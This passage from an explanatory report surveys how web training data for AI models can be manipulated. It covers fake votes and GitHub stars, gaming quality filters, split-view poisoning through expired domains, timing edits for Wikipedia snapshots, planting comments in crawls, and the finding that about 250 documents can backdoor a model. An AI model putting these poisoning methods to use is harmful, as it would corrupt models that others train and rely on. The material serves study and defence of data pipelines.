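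Burns notes that the highest-ranked sites, such as Wikipedia and YouTube, are also among those that chatbots cite most. He thinks genuine authority is probably the main reason for this overlap and leaves open whether training contributes. Link spam and the crawler's use of links are both well known, but nobody he cites has measured whether bought links change a model.

Some researchers have also used links to choose training documents after the crawl. In *Hubs or Fringes* (2026), the best mixture took half its documents from hosts that connect otherwise separate parts of the web and half from hosts at the other end of the link ranking. This mixture improved average benchmark results by 1.6% over random selection, compared with 2.5% for a quality classifier alone and 4% for the two together. The mixture's success suggests that a high link rank does not simply measure how useful a site's text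 is.

### Votes

OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose the training data for GPT-2, the language model it released in 2019. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, calls the dataset WebText and describes it as millions of web pages. According to *WebText Background*, the documentation for an open imitation called OpenWebText2, OpenAI collected every address linked by December 2017 from a Reddit post with a score of at least 3, then removed duplicates and Wikipedia. The score, or karma, is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. OpenAI treated it as a sign that other users found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny", according to a passage from the GPT-2 paper quoted in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*.

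A new Reddit post starts with one point from its author, so upvotes from two friends or two spare accounts could have put the page it linked to into WebText. Probably nobody did this to influence GPT-2, because OpenAI described the rule only after it had collected the pages. But people who promoted websites on Reddit already had a reason to arrange votes. OpenAI didn't release WebText, so outsiders can't count how many promoted pages it contained.

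Votes have a less direct influence in *DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for comparing training datasets. It trained a quality classifier on 400,000 examples, half of them random web documents labelled as low quality. The high-quality half combined 100,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, with questions from the Reddit community Explain Like I'm Five, each paired with its highest-scoring answer. Two extra votes could change which answer the classifier learned from, but that would affect only one example in 400,000. A voting habit shared across the community matters much more, because the classifier applies it to the entire web. The habit also influences other datasets that reuse the classifier, such as *GneissWeb* (2025), a web corpus that used it alongside a classifier of its own.

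Votes can also serve as labels in post-training. Developers use preference datasets to teach a model which of two answers people like better, and some of these datasets label the answer with more upvotes as the better one. A bought vote can then reverse the label directly, with no classifier in between to weaken its effect. None of the sources on these datasets measures how manipulated votes change a model.

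### Stars on GitHub

Programmers star a repository (a project's collection of code) on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, to bookmark it or show appreciation. Sellers offer stars in batches of 50 or 100. For *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (2026), He, Kapravelos and colleagues searched the records of 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 to find out how common this practice is.

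Their tool looked for two patterns. In one, an account stars a single repository, does almost nothing else, and then becomes inactive. In the other, at least 50 accounts star the same group of at least ten repositories, and each repository gets 25 or more of those stars within 30 days. The second pattern is hard for a seller to avoid, because the seller has to deliver the stars on time and wants to reuse the accounts.

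The tool flagged 6.0 million stars in 26,254 repositories. Some of these repositories were probably innocent, because fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal. He and colleagues therefore kept only repositories that had gained more than 50 suspected fake stars in a single month, where suspected fakes made up over half of that month's stars and over a tenth of the repository's total. That left 18,617 repositories, about 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

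In a test on a known malware campaign, the tool found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts. Nobody can tell from outside whether a particular star is genuine, so there was no direct way to measure false alarms. But by January 2025, 90% of the flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. Most of the deleted ones were named as if they contained pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and were probably malware. The problem also grew quickly, and in July 2024, the peak month, about one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars showed signs of a fake campaign.

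As advertising, the stars mostly failed. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories reached GitHub's list of trending projects in the five programming languages that He and colleagues could check. They also estimated how fake stars related to later real ones:

| Change in one month | Real stars next month | Month after | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more real stars | +0.36% | +0.15% | +0.10% |
| 1% more fake stars | +0.07% | +0.03% | −0.04% |

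These are correlations. He and colleagues point out that an inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and attract fewer real ones.

Buying stars may help someone get code into a training set even if the code attracts no real users, because a filter that requires a minimum number of stars counts purchased ones immediately. PolyCoder, a code model from 2022, was trained on repositories with at least 50 stars, which is also the smallest batch that sellers usually offer. But SantaCoder, a 2023 model, performed significantly worse when it was trained only on repositories with five or more stars. That gives later developers a good reason to avoid the filter, though some may still use it.

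Most of the flagged repositories also vanish quickly. About 84% were active for less than ten days, so a dataset builder would have to copy GitHub at the right moment to include them. He and colleagues document the fraud well but didn't examine training data, so we can't infer from their numbers how much fake-starred code any model has learned from.

### What a quality classifier rewards

Quality classifiers avoid counting votes or links for each page and score the text itself. The one in *DataComp-LM* uses fastText, a simple program that needs no expensive hardware. It assigns a learned vector to each word and pair of neighbouring words, averages the vectors into a single vector z, and computes

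p(high quality) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·z − b))

where w and b are also learned. A page gets a high probability if its wording resembles the high-quality examples more than the low-quality ones. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the page is true, or on who wrote it and why.

A quality classifier's negative examples matter as much as its positive ones. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examines a classifier trained on the same kinds of text. The classifier gave some plainly nonsensical documents a 100% probability of being high quality and some informative, well-written ones 0%. Its low-quality training examples came from the ordinary web, which includes plenty of good writing, so it had learned to give low scores to good pages that read like ordinary web pages.

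Another way to judge quality, instead of relying on Reddit users, is to have a large language model grade a sample of documents and train a small, fast model to imitate the grades. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, needed such a classifier because simple rules don't remove grammatical gambling, SEO and advertising text. The researchers trained a medium-sized model on about 6,000 documents that a language model had graded from 0 to 5, and it matched the exact grade 70.7% of the time. It was too slow for the whole corpus, so they trained a fastText model on some 480,000 of its decisions. The fastText model agreed with the medium-sized model 94.4% of the time and ran about 90 times as fast. The final filter is therefore two steps removed from the language model's grades, and the 94.4% measures only the second step.

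Style can influence these grades separately from content. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) scored documents before and after a model rewrote them in an encyclopaedic style, without being told to add information. The average score rose with all three classifiers they tested, and a small percentage of the documents went from rejected to accepted. Students who graded 100 of the documents, from among those whose scores had changed most, gave lower marks than the language model whose grading method the classifiers imitate, so part of the problem lies in the original grades. The researchers didn't train a model on the rewritten text, so we don't know whether including it in training data does any harm.

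### Why polite advertising passes

KenLM, another common filter, measures how predictable a text is to a simple model trained on good writing. The measure is called perplexity:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σₖ log p(xₖ | preceding words) )

Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average pretraining loss on a text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is 100. A perplexity filter drops text that scores high under a model usually trained on Wikipedia. *Rethinking KenLM* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2024) observes that advertising can pass because advertisers usually write politely. The paper's example is a casino advertisement that describes withdrawal times and registration in neat sentences. A model trained only on good text has no information about what makes such a page undesirable.

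Kim and colleagues added a second KenLM trained on spam messages and tweets, for which low perplexity is a bad sign. They converted both perplexities to standard scores (distances from the average, in standard deviations) and combined them:

score = 0.7 × z_good − 0.3 × z_bad

Lower combined scores are better. Suppose a textbook page and a casino advertisement both have a z_good of −0.5, so the ordinary filter can't separate them. If the advertisement closely resembles spam, with a z_bad of −2, its combined score is −0.35 + 0.6 = 0.25. If the textbook page has a z_bad of +1, its combined score is −0.35 − 0.3 = −0.65, and it is much more likely to stay.

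They tested the method on 211 million documents and measured how many of the good ones each filter kept:

| Filter | Good documents kept in the best 30% | In the best 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Wikipedia | 55.3% | 85.1% |
| Trained on papers and textbooks | 70.6% | 92.0% |
| Trained on spam and tweets | 34.0% | 70.3% |
| Papers and textbooks, combined with spam and tweets | 81.9% | 96.5% |

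A random choice would keep 30% and 60%, so resemblance to spam is a weak signal alone but useful in combination. However, "good" here means a high score from a classifier of educational value. The table therefore shows how well a filter that needs little compute reproduces one that needs much more. It doesn't measure how much advertising still gets through. Kim and colleagues show examples of advertisements that their method caught, but they didn't count how many it caught or train a language model on the filtered text.

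Filtering is harder in languages with less text. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), a report on an Arabic model, compares three fastText classifiers with human judgements. On one set of documents, two of the classifiers had high accuracy but identified none of the good documents. This can happen when good documents are rare. If 5 in 100 are good, a classifier that rejects everything is right 95% of the time.

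Developers may also be less willing to discard scarce text. *Fanar* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes an Arabic-centred model from Qatar whose developers first trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then used an education classifier to cut the set to 0.8 trillion. Arabic made up 40% of the first set and 50% of the second, or about 0.4 trillion tokens in each, while English fell from 0.5 to about 0.32 trillion. The reduction came from English and code. The shares are rounded, though, and the team may have filtered the Arabic text and repeated what was left.

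### Text that looks like an exam

In *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested what classifiers favour. They hid 35 questions with answers, taken from three benchmarks that developers use to compare models, among 99,965 ordinary web documents and had four classifiers rank all 100,000.

The *DataComp-LM* classifier put every question from two of the benchmarks, 25 in all, in the top 5%. A builder who kept only that 5% would have all 25 among 5,000 documents, which raises their share twentyfold, from 0.025% to 0.5%. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, an education-focused selection from FineWeb, also ranked benchmark questions high. Godey and colleagues' own classifier, trained on grades for accuracy, clarity and general usefulness, did not noticeably favour them.

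The training examples plausibly explain this. Highly voted Reddit answers and chatbot conversations consist of a question, a direct answer and a short explanation, and so do exam questions. This similarity can distort a corpus even if nobody planned it. A marketer who writes product pages as questions and answers, perhaps only to rank well in search results, may also get a better score without trying to.

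Godey and colleagues also searched real training datasets for questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. The training data of OLMo 2, whose builders used the *DataComp-LM* classifier, contained exact matches for 24% of the questions. The figure was 1% for the previous version of OLMo, which used a different classifier. The datasets differed in other ways, and some matches were generic phrases that could occur anywhere.

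OLMo 2 scored 6.2 percentage points higher on the matched questions than on the others. But a Mistral model of similar size, trained on different data, also scored 5.4 points higher on them. The matched questions may be easier, or they may have leaked into many training sets. The experiment shows that some classifiers favour exam-like text, but not how much this raised any model's score.

Builders still have a reason to keep such classifiers, because they often choose filters based on benchmark results. Godey and colleagues' models, trained on text selected for general quality, scored below most rivals of their size on benchmarks, but a language model acting as judge tended to prefer their writing.

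### When gaming a filter pays

Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turned it into a game. In the terms of web data, a dataset builder first publishes a filter f, which gives +1 to pages it keeps and −1 to pages it drops. An author with page x can then change it to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and picks the version that maximises

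f(x′) − c(x, x′)

An author gains 2 when a page goes from dropped to kept, so they rewrite a rejected page only if doing so subtracts less than 2 from the author's payoff. The builder's payoff is the share of pages for which the filter's decision matches the quality of the original page. The game therefore treats every rewrite as cosmetic. If an author actually improves a page to pass the filter, the builder should want to keep it, but keeping it doesn't add to the builder's payoff.

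Take four pages with quality scores from 0 to 100, and suppose that raising a score by one point costs 0.1.

| Page | Score | Worth keeping? | Cost to reach 50 | Cost to reach 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook chapter | 85 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Article on bicycle brakes | 60 | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| Polished casino advertisement | 45 | No | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Crude spam | 20 | No | 3.0 | 4.5 |

If nobody games the filter, a threshold of 50 sorts all four correctly. Once the advertiser learns about the filter, a rewrite costing 0.5 gets the casino page in. Raising the threshold to 65 keeps the page out, because the rewrite would then cost 2.0, which is more than it is worth to the advertiser. But the brake article also fails at 65, because the hobbyist who wrote it has never heard of the filter and changes nothing. Keeping the casino page out takes a threshold of at least 65, and keeping the brake article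 in takes one of at most 60, so no threshold sorts all four correctly.

If the hobbyist knows about the filter, a rewrite requiring 0.5 units of effort gets the article through, and a threshold of 65 works perfectly. But the hobbyist has made that effort only to satisfy the filter. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) calls the effort that deserving people actually make the "cost of strategy". Earlier work instead measured the "social burden", which is the least effort deserving people would need to make to be accepted, whether or not they make it.

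The example understates the builder's problem, because it assumes the advertiser spends separately on each page. An advertiser who rewrites one template and uses it for 1,000 casino pages spends only 0.002 per page to reach 65. Raising the threshold then does little to stop the advertiser but still shuts out the hobbyist.

Keeping the filter secret might help, but Hardt and colleagues argue that secrets leak and that outsiders can often work out a filter from its decisions. They therefore looked for filters that perform well even when everyone knows them. If the cost of changing a page depends only on the difference between a value for the new page and a value for the old one, as in the example, an efficient algorithm can come close to the best possible filter. Without that restriction, even approximating the best filter is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. *On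 the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a related hardness result for the easier goal of finding a filter that no small change would improve.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a message. Removing a link to malware, for instance, is expensive because the link is the reason for sending the message. A classifier that accounted for these costs beat a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little. Applied to web text, the approach would favour features that an author can't remove without defeating the purpose of the page. The casino's owner can easily fix an advertisement's grammar, but has to leave in the casino's name.

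## How altered content gets into a dataset

Most research on data poisoning, including that of Carlini and Terzis, assumes the altered content is already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues point out that hundreds of papers start this way, and ask instead whether an outsider could get chosen content into someone else's dataset. They assume an attacker who has little money or skill and no inside knowledge, but who can change what a small number of web addresses return.

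An attacker could buy an expired domain that a dataset already points to, or edit a Wikipedia article minutes before Wikipedia's operators copy it for download. In both cases the attacker knows in advance what the dataset builder will use. Someone who posts comments on strangers' web pages doesn't know which pages will be used, so they have to post many more comments to compensate.

### Addresses that change hands

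Many dataset builders, including LAION, publish the addresses of pictures instead of the pictures themselves, because pictures are expensive to store (LAION-5B's would fill several hundred terabytes) and redistributing them raises privacy and copyright problems. People who download the pictures later assume that each address still returns the picture the builder saw, and most of these datasets include no way to check.

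The assumption fails because domain names are rented. If the swimwear shop in LAION-5B closed and stopped paying for its domain, a stranger could buy the name and put any picture at the address of the heart-shaped sunglasses. The dataset would still pair that address with the shop's old caption, which the stranger couldn't change. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's builder and anyone who downloads the images later see different things at the same address.

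To find out how many addresses were for sale, they looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed to find it. Then they checked which of the expired domains a registrar would sell, leaving out those that resellers had already bought, because these are often expensive. Six of the ten datasets show the range:

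| Dataset | Released | Pictures listed | On expired domains | Share that $1,000 would buy (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

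Older datasets generally have more expired addresses, but even new ones have some. COYO-700M, another set of pictures with web captions, came out on 30 August 2022. Carlini and colleagues checked it the same day and found that $1,000 would buy the expired addresses for 0.1% of its pictures. Its builders had spent nearly a year collecting addresses, and some of the early ones had expired before the release.

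The paper's best-known figure is $60 a year. At July 2023 prices, an attacker would have paid no more than that for 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M by first buying the domains with the most pictures per dollar. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 pictures. The remaining domains have fewer pictures per dollar, so $1,000 would have bought only about five times as many. The paper uses 0.01% as its benchmark because that was enough for the backdoor that Carlini and Terzis had planted.

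Carlini and Terzis had written their own captions, though, which someone who buys a domain can't do. To test whether existing captions would work, Carlini and colleagues chose ten wrong labels, such as "apple", and for each one found 1,000 pictures that were hosted on cheap domains and already had the word in their captions. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced each set of 1,000 with a single unrelated photograph, then trained a CLIP model on the result. The model gave the photograph the chosen label in six of the ten cases, even though each set was only 0.00025% of the data. In a parallel test, they used captions that LAION had tagged as unsafe, and Stable Diffusion's filter for sexual images then flagged nine out of ten harmless photographs.

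All these attacks went into one training run, so the success rates are rough estimates. Still, LAION-400M is more than 100 times the size of the 3-million-pair dataset in the earlier experiments, so their results weren't just a product of small datasets.

Split-view poisoning reaches only people who download the pictures after the domain has changed hands. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error in place of every picture, and logged the requests. About 15 million requests arrived each month, many from general web crawlers. The researchers counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the pictures they controlled in a dataset, and those pictures made up at least half of the address's requests. By this test, they saw at least 29 downloads of Conceptual Captions and 10 of LAION-400M each month, and more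 than 800 across all the datasets over six months. The test misses anyone who downloads only part of a dataset, as most users of the billion-picture datasets do.

The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already done this, and found none. They still had the original pictures for Conceptual Captions, so they could search for domains that had changed both owner and pictures. Only one domain with more than ten pictures had changed both. It belonged to a reseller whose server answered every request for a picture with an advertisement. Anyone who downloaded the dataset then would have trained on the advertisement under the old captions. This distortion was incidental, because the reseller presumably wanted to sell the domain or earn money from visitors.

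Within nine months of the LAION-400M dataset's release, 183 million of its pictures had changed at least slightly. Researchers checked a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved and saw nothing malicious, but a small attack would be easy to miss among so many ordinary changes.

### File hashes and what they cost

The remedy that Carlini and colleagues propose is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. The builder publishes the hash H(x) of each picture x next to its address. Whoever later downloads a picture x′ from that address keeps it only if

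H(x′) = H(x)

With a standard hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make a second picture with the same hash as the first, so a domain's new owner can't substitute a picture that would pass a hash check.

However, the check also rejects pictures with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million pictures the researchers had downloaded for Conceptual Captions in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. The other 1.8 million had changed, for example because a website resized or recompressed them. A downloader who insists on matching hashes therefore loses 62% of the pictures that are still available. Perceptual hashes, which change little when a picture is resized, would keep more of them. But an attacker can alter a picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so perceptual hashes give little protection.

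Six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, added SHA-256 hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. The researchers also added a hash check to the download program that had made about three quarters of the requests in their logs, but the check is optional. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Nobody had saved LAION-400M's original files, so its hashes presumably come from a later download and protect only against changes made after that.

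Publishing hashes also doesn't help unless people check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two collections of celebrity faces, already had hashes when the study began. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found that only one of the six verified the hashes.

The conference committee that accepted the paper complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it doesn't break any existing defence. The researchers replied that these checks were missing from every large dataset of the past decade. They added that datasets might continue to lack them because many people would rather have a more accurate model than a more secure one.

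### Edits timed for a snapshot

Hashes don't help with a source that is supposed to change. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live articles and offers complete snapshots for download instead, so dataset builders use those. The builders rely on volunteer editors to remove vandalism, and about half of the reversions on the English Wikipedia happen within five minutes. But if the program that makes the snapshot copies an article during the ten minutes that a false sentence is up, the sentence stays in that snapshot permanently.

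Vandalism added at a random time will almost never be copied into a Wikipedia snapshot. Carlini and colleagues describe an attack they call frontrunning, in which the attacker predicts when an article will be copied and edits it shortly before. In 2022 this time was easy to predict. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, made snapshots of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month and published their progress live. Each snapshot took nearly a day. Several programs each copied a share of the articles in numerical order, at a pace that hardly varied between snapshots. For most articles, the researchers could predict the time of copying to within about 30 minutes, though they knew the true times only to within about 30 minutes.

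They then estimated what share of malicious edits a snapshot would capture:

captured share = average over all articles of (1 − r) × s

An early edit is more likely to be reverted before the snapshot program copies the article, while a late one may miss the copying altogether. An edit made an hour before the copying would survive about a third of the time, since 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. But the attacker doesn't know exactly when the program will copy the article. The researchers therefore assumed the worst case for every article, in which the edit had to come before the earliest time the program could have copied the article and survive until the latest. With the best timing under these assumptions, the snapshot captured 6.5% of edits.

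The 6.5% estimate is probably low for a single edit's chance of getting into the dataset, and an attacker could also try the same article again. But nobody could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia this way, because the site limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals, which the estimate ignores. The estimate is also indirect, because Carlini and colleagues thought it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia for a test. They instead searched editors' comments from 18 months of edit records for words that usually indicate a reversion.

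Smaller language editions were mostly more exposed than the English one. Of 35 other languages, 22 had a higher captured share than English. The median was 8.2%, and the range was 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers mainly attribute this to timing rather than to a shortage of volunteers. A small edition takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, which makes the copying times easier to predict. Some very small editions, such as Slovak and Slovenian, had low shares only because their few edits made it hard to work out when the program had copied each article, so their low shares don't show that they were safe.

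The exposure matters more in these languages because less other text is available. Datasets for many languages usually draw more heavily on Wikipedia than English datasets do, and the multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, was trained only on Wikipedia.

### Random order, or a day's delay

Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order over a full day, so that an attacker can't tell when to edit. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, though usually much less, because a few long-lasting edits raise the average. A malicious edit would then have about a 10% chance (2.5/24) of being in the article when it is copied, compared with about a third for an edit made an hour before a predictable copy. The 6.5% is lower than both because of its worst-case assumptions. Random order takes little effort, but an attacker can defeat it by repeatedly restoring the edit from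 new accounts.

The other remedy is to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. The snapshot would be a day older, and somebody would have to decide whose corrections count, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. Neither remedy does much to protect articles that few people watch, or to catch false statements that look right to editors.

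Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem before the paper appeared. The Wikimedia Foundation has since changed its snapshots, though apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a discussion on the foundation's public task tracker, records a January 2026 decision to make only one snapshot a month and to release a new, more stable export. The foundation now recommends this export over the older files on its download page, *Wikimedia Downloads*. Monthly snapshots give an attacker fewer opportunities, but the schedule is still public. The maintainers confirmed in *SQL metadata files problem*, replying to a complaint from The Anome, that they still produce the accompanying database files on the 1st of each month.

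The new export also comes with SHA-256 hashes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). These let people check that the file they downloaded is the one Wikimedia published. They don't protect against frontrunning, because a malicious edit captured in the snapshot is part of the published file, so the hash still matches. Neither random order nor a waiting period comes up in these discussions, so it is unclear whether Wikimedia adopted either.

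Dataset builders can avoid the public schedule on their own by using Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service. It provides bulk copies on a schedule the customer chooses, which an outsider would find much harder to predict.

### Comments on other people's pages

Most web text in training corpora comes from general crawls such as Common Crawl, rather than from published lists or Wikipedia. Outsiders cannot be sure which pages the next crawl will include, and there is no trusted original to compare those pages with. Graf and colleagues studied how an attacker might still get text into such a crawl by using software to post comments on a very large number of other people's pages.

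A commenter controls only a few sentences on a web page, but dataset builders treat the page as a single document. Text-extraction software usually keeps comments along with the article, and filters then score them together. If a hobbyist's article on bicycle brakes scores well, a stranger's comment below it enters the dataset too.

Graf and colleagues call their method for estimating the inclusion probability HalfLife. It multiplies three probabilities, each of which applies only to the pages that passed the step before:

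P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that an outsider can put text on the page. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To estimate P(captured), they replaced the comments in their saved copies of these pages with questions and answers of about 37 words, then ran the text-extraction program the Olmo team used. The new text survived 71.9% of the time. To estimate P(not filtered), they applied the filters the Olmo team used to build Dolma 3, the training corpus for Olmo 3. The rule filters, the language filter and the quality classifier together passed 5.5% of the pages.

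Starting from a million crawled pages, the estimate works out like this:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rule filters | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes as English | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Page passes quality scoring | 47.1% | 1,340 |

Multiplying 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 gives about 0.0013, or 0.13%, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. The language filter accounts for much of the loss, but it mainly removes pages that someone writing in English would not have chosen. If the other steps worked the same way for English pages alone, those pages would have about a 0.33% chance of being included.

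The wording of the comment seems to matter little. When the pages kept their original comments, 7.2% passed the filters, and Graf and colleagues don't consider the difference from 5.5% significant. They also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. Both results would be expected if passing the filters depends mostly on the rest of the page.

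To show that 0.13% is not negligible, the researchers compare it with Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. But the first figure is a share of crawled pages, and the second is a share of the finished corpus. Filtering removes most crawled pages, so the comparison probably understates the share of planted comments in what is left. However, reaching 0.13% would require the attacker to comment on every page that has a comment section, or roughly 70 to 100 million pages in a monthly crawl of 2 to 3 billion addresses.

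### How many pages an attacker would need

A realistic attacker would aim for a fixed number of documents. To get n of them into the corpus with an inclusion probability of p, the attacker has to try about n/p pages. Graf and colleagues take n = 250, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor in an earlier experiment. With p = 0.0013, that gives

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

The attacker would find no comments on 96.6% of the 190,000 pages and move on. The attacker would post one comment on each of the remaining pages, or about 6,500 in total, which is not many for an automated program.

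The estimate may also be too low because the 3.4% includes pages where only people with an account can comment. In the paper's breakdown by platform, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment software, or 23%, had a form that anyone could use without an account. Those totals don't match the 3.4% in the main text, so only the proportion is useful here. If the account requirement kept the attacker off all the other pages, the inclusion probability would drop to 0.03%, and 250 documents would take roughly 800,000 pages. That is still within the range of 100,000 to 1 million the researchers suggest for less favourable conditions.

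Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test websites, to avoid harming real ones. Their estimate therefore doesn't account for protections that aren't visible in a page's static HTML, such as server software that blocks automated posts, or for moderators who delete spam later. It also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so it assumes that the crawler will return while the comment is still there. The researchers tested removing duplicate documents, which made no difference, but the Olmo team also removed repeated passages, which might catch a comment that appears on thousands of pages.

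These omissions all make 0.13% too high for an attacker who picks pages at random, though one who picks them carefully might do better. The estimate also covers only one open pipeline. Removing comments before filtering would bring the probability close to zero, and nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how many of those laboratories do this.

### Why automated advertisements stay out

Graf and colleagues also tried HalfLife on programmatic advertisements, which at first seem an easier way to get altered content into a dataset. A website leaves space for an advertisement, an advertising network auctions that space whenever somebody opens the page, and the winning advertisement appears without the site owner's direct approval. Anyone who can pay could put a message on thousands of respectable sites, with no moderator to delete it.

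However, these advertisements don't reach the corpus. In the same December 2025 crawl, the researchers found 1.06 million advertising units on about 330,000 pages. Of these, 92.9% were empty placeholders and 0.15% were picture banners without readable text. They could not classify the remaining 6.9%, but they found no text advertisements. Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it and doesn't run the scripts that start the auction, so the advertisements never load.

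Some other crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers revisited 10,000 of the pages with a browser that ran scripts and waited for the ad auctions to finish. Most of the ad spaces filled this time, but 75.9% of the units were frames from another website, whose contents browsers keep separate from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% had text in the page itself. Two thirds of these contained topic suggestions that Google shows when nobody buys the space, and the rest contained stray program code. P(captured) is therefore practically zero for advertisers' own words, which makes the whole product practically zero too, however many spaces an attacker buys.

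This result applies only to advertisements that a network places automatically. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles, affiliate links and advertisements that a site sells directly, because the site's owner has to agree to each one, which would make it hard for an attacker to place them in bulk. A sponsored article is part of the page's ordinary text, so text extraction would normally keep it.

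## How much altered text it takes to change a model

Graf and colleagues set the commenter's target at 250 documents because that number had been enough to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Most people who want to influence a model have other aims. A car maker's marketer wants a chatbot to prefer one brand whenever anybody asks, and a protester may want the model to get worse at everything. 250 documents may not be enough for either aim.

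### Why the dose depends on the effect

Researchers test for a backdoor by checking whether the planted behaviour is common with the trigger and absent without it. A shifted preference or belief needs no trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about the subject. Researchers usually test for it by comparing the probabilities the model gives to two statements, such as "Citroen is more reliable than Renault" and the same sentence with the names swapped. A general loss of quality affects all subjects, and researchers measure it as a rise in perplexity on ordinary text.

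These effects plausibly need different doses because the planted text has different amounts of competition. Because pretraining fits the frequencies in the corpus, n planted endings to a sentence, competing with m ordinary ones, push the model's probability for the planted version towards

q = n / (n + m)

An attacker picks a trigger that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so nearly all the text containing it is planted, however large the corpus is. The attacker only has to supply enough examples for the model to learn the pattern. A planted preference for one brand over another competes with whatever the web already contains about the two brands. A thousand planted passages make up half of the relevant text if there are a thousand others, but only 1% if there are 99,000, and a larger corpus usually contains more of them. A model's general quality depends on the whole corpus, so it is natural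 to measure the amount of altered text that affects it as a percentage.

This is only a rough argument, because models generalise from one sentence to another, and the experiments support it only in part.

### 250 documents for a backdoor

Researchers also used to state the amount of poisoned text needed for a backdoor as a percentage of the training set. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues mostly poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, or 100 million tokens. In a corpus the size of FineWeb, which has 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 15 billion tokens, and few outsiders could place that much text. If a backdoor requires a fixed percentage, larger training sets are harder to poison.

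Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set and repeated every combination three times.

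Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase passed 200 at every model size.

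The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest training set was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016 = 0.00016%

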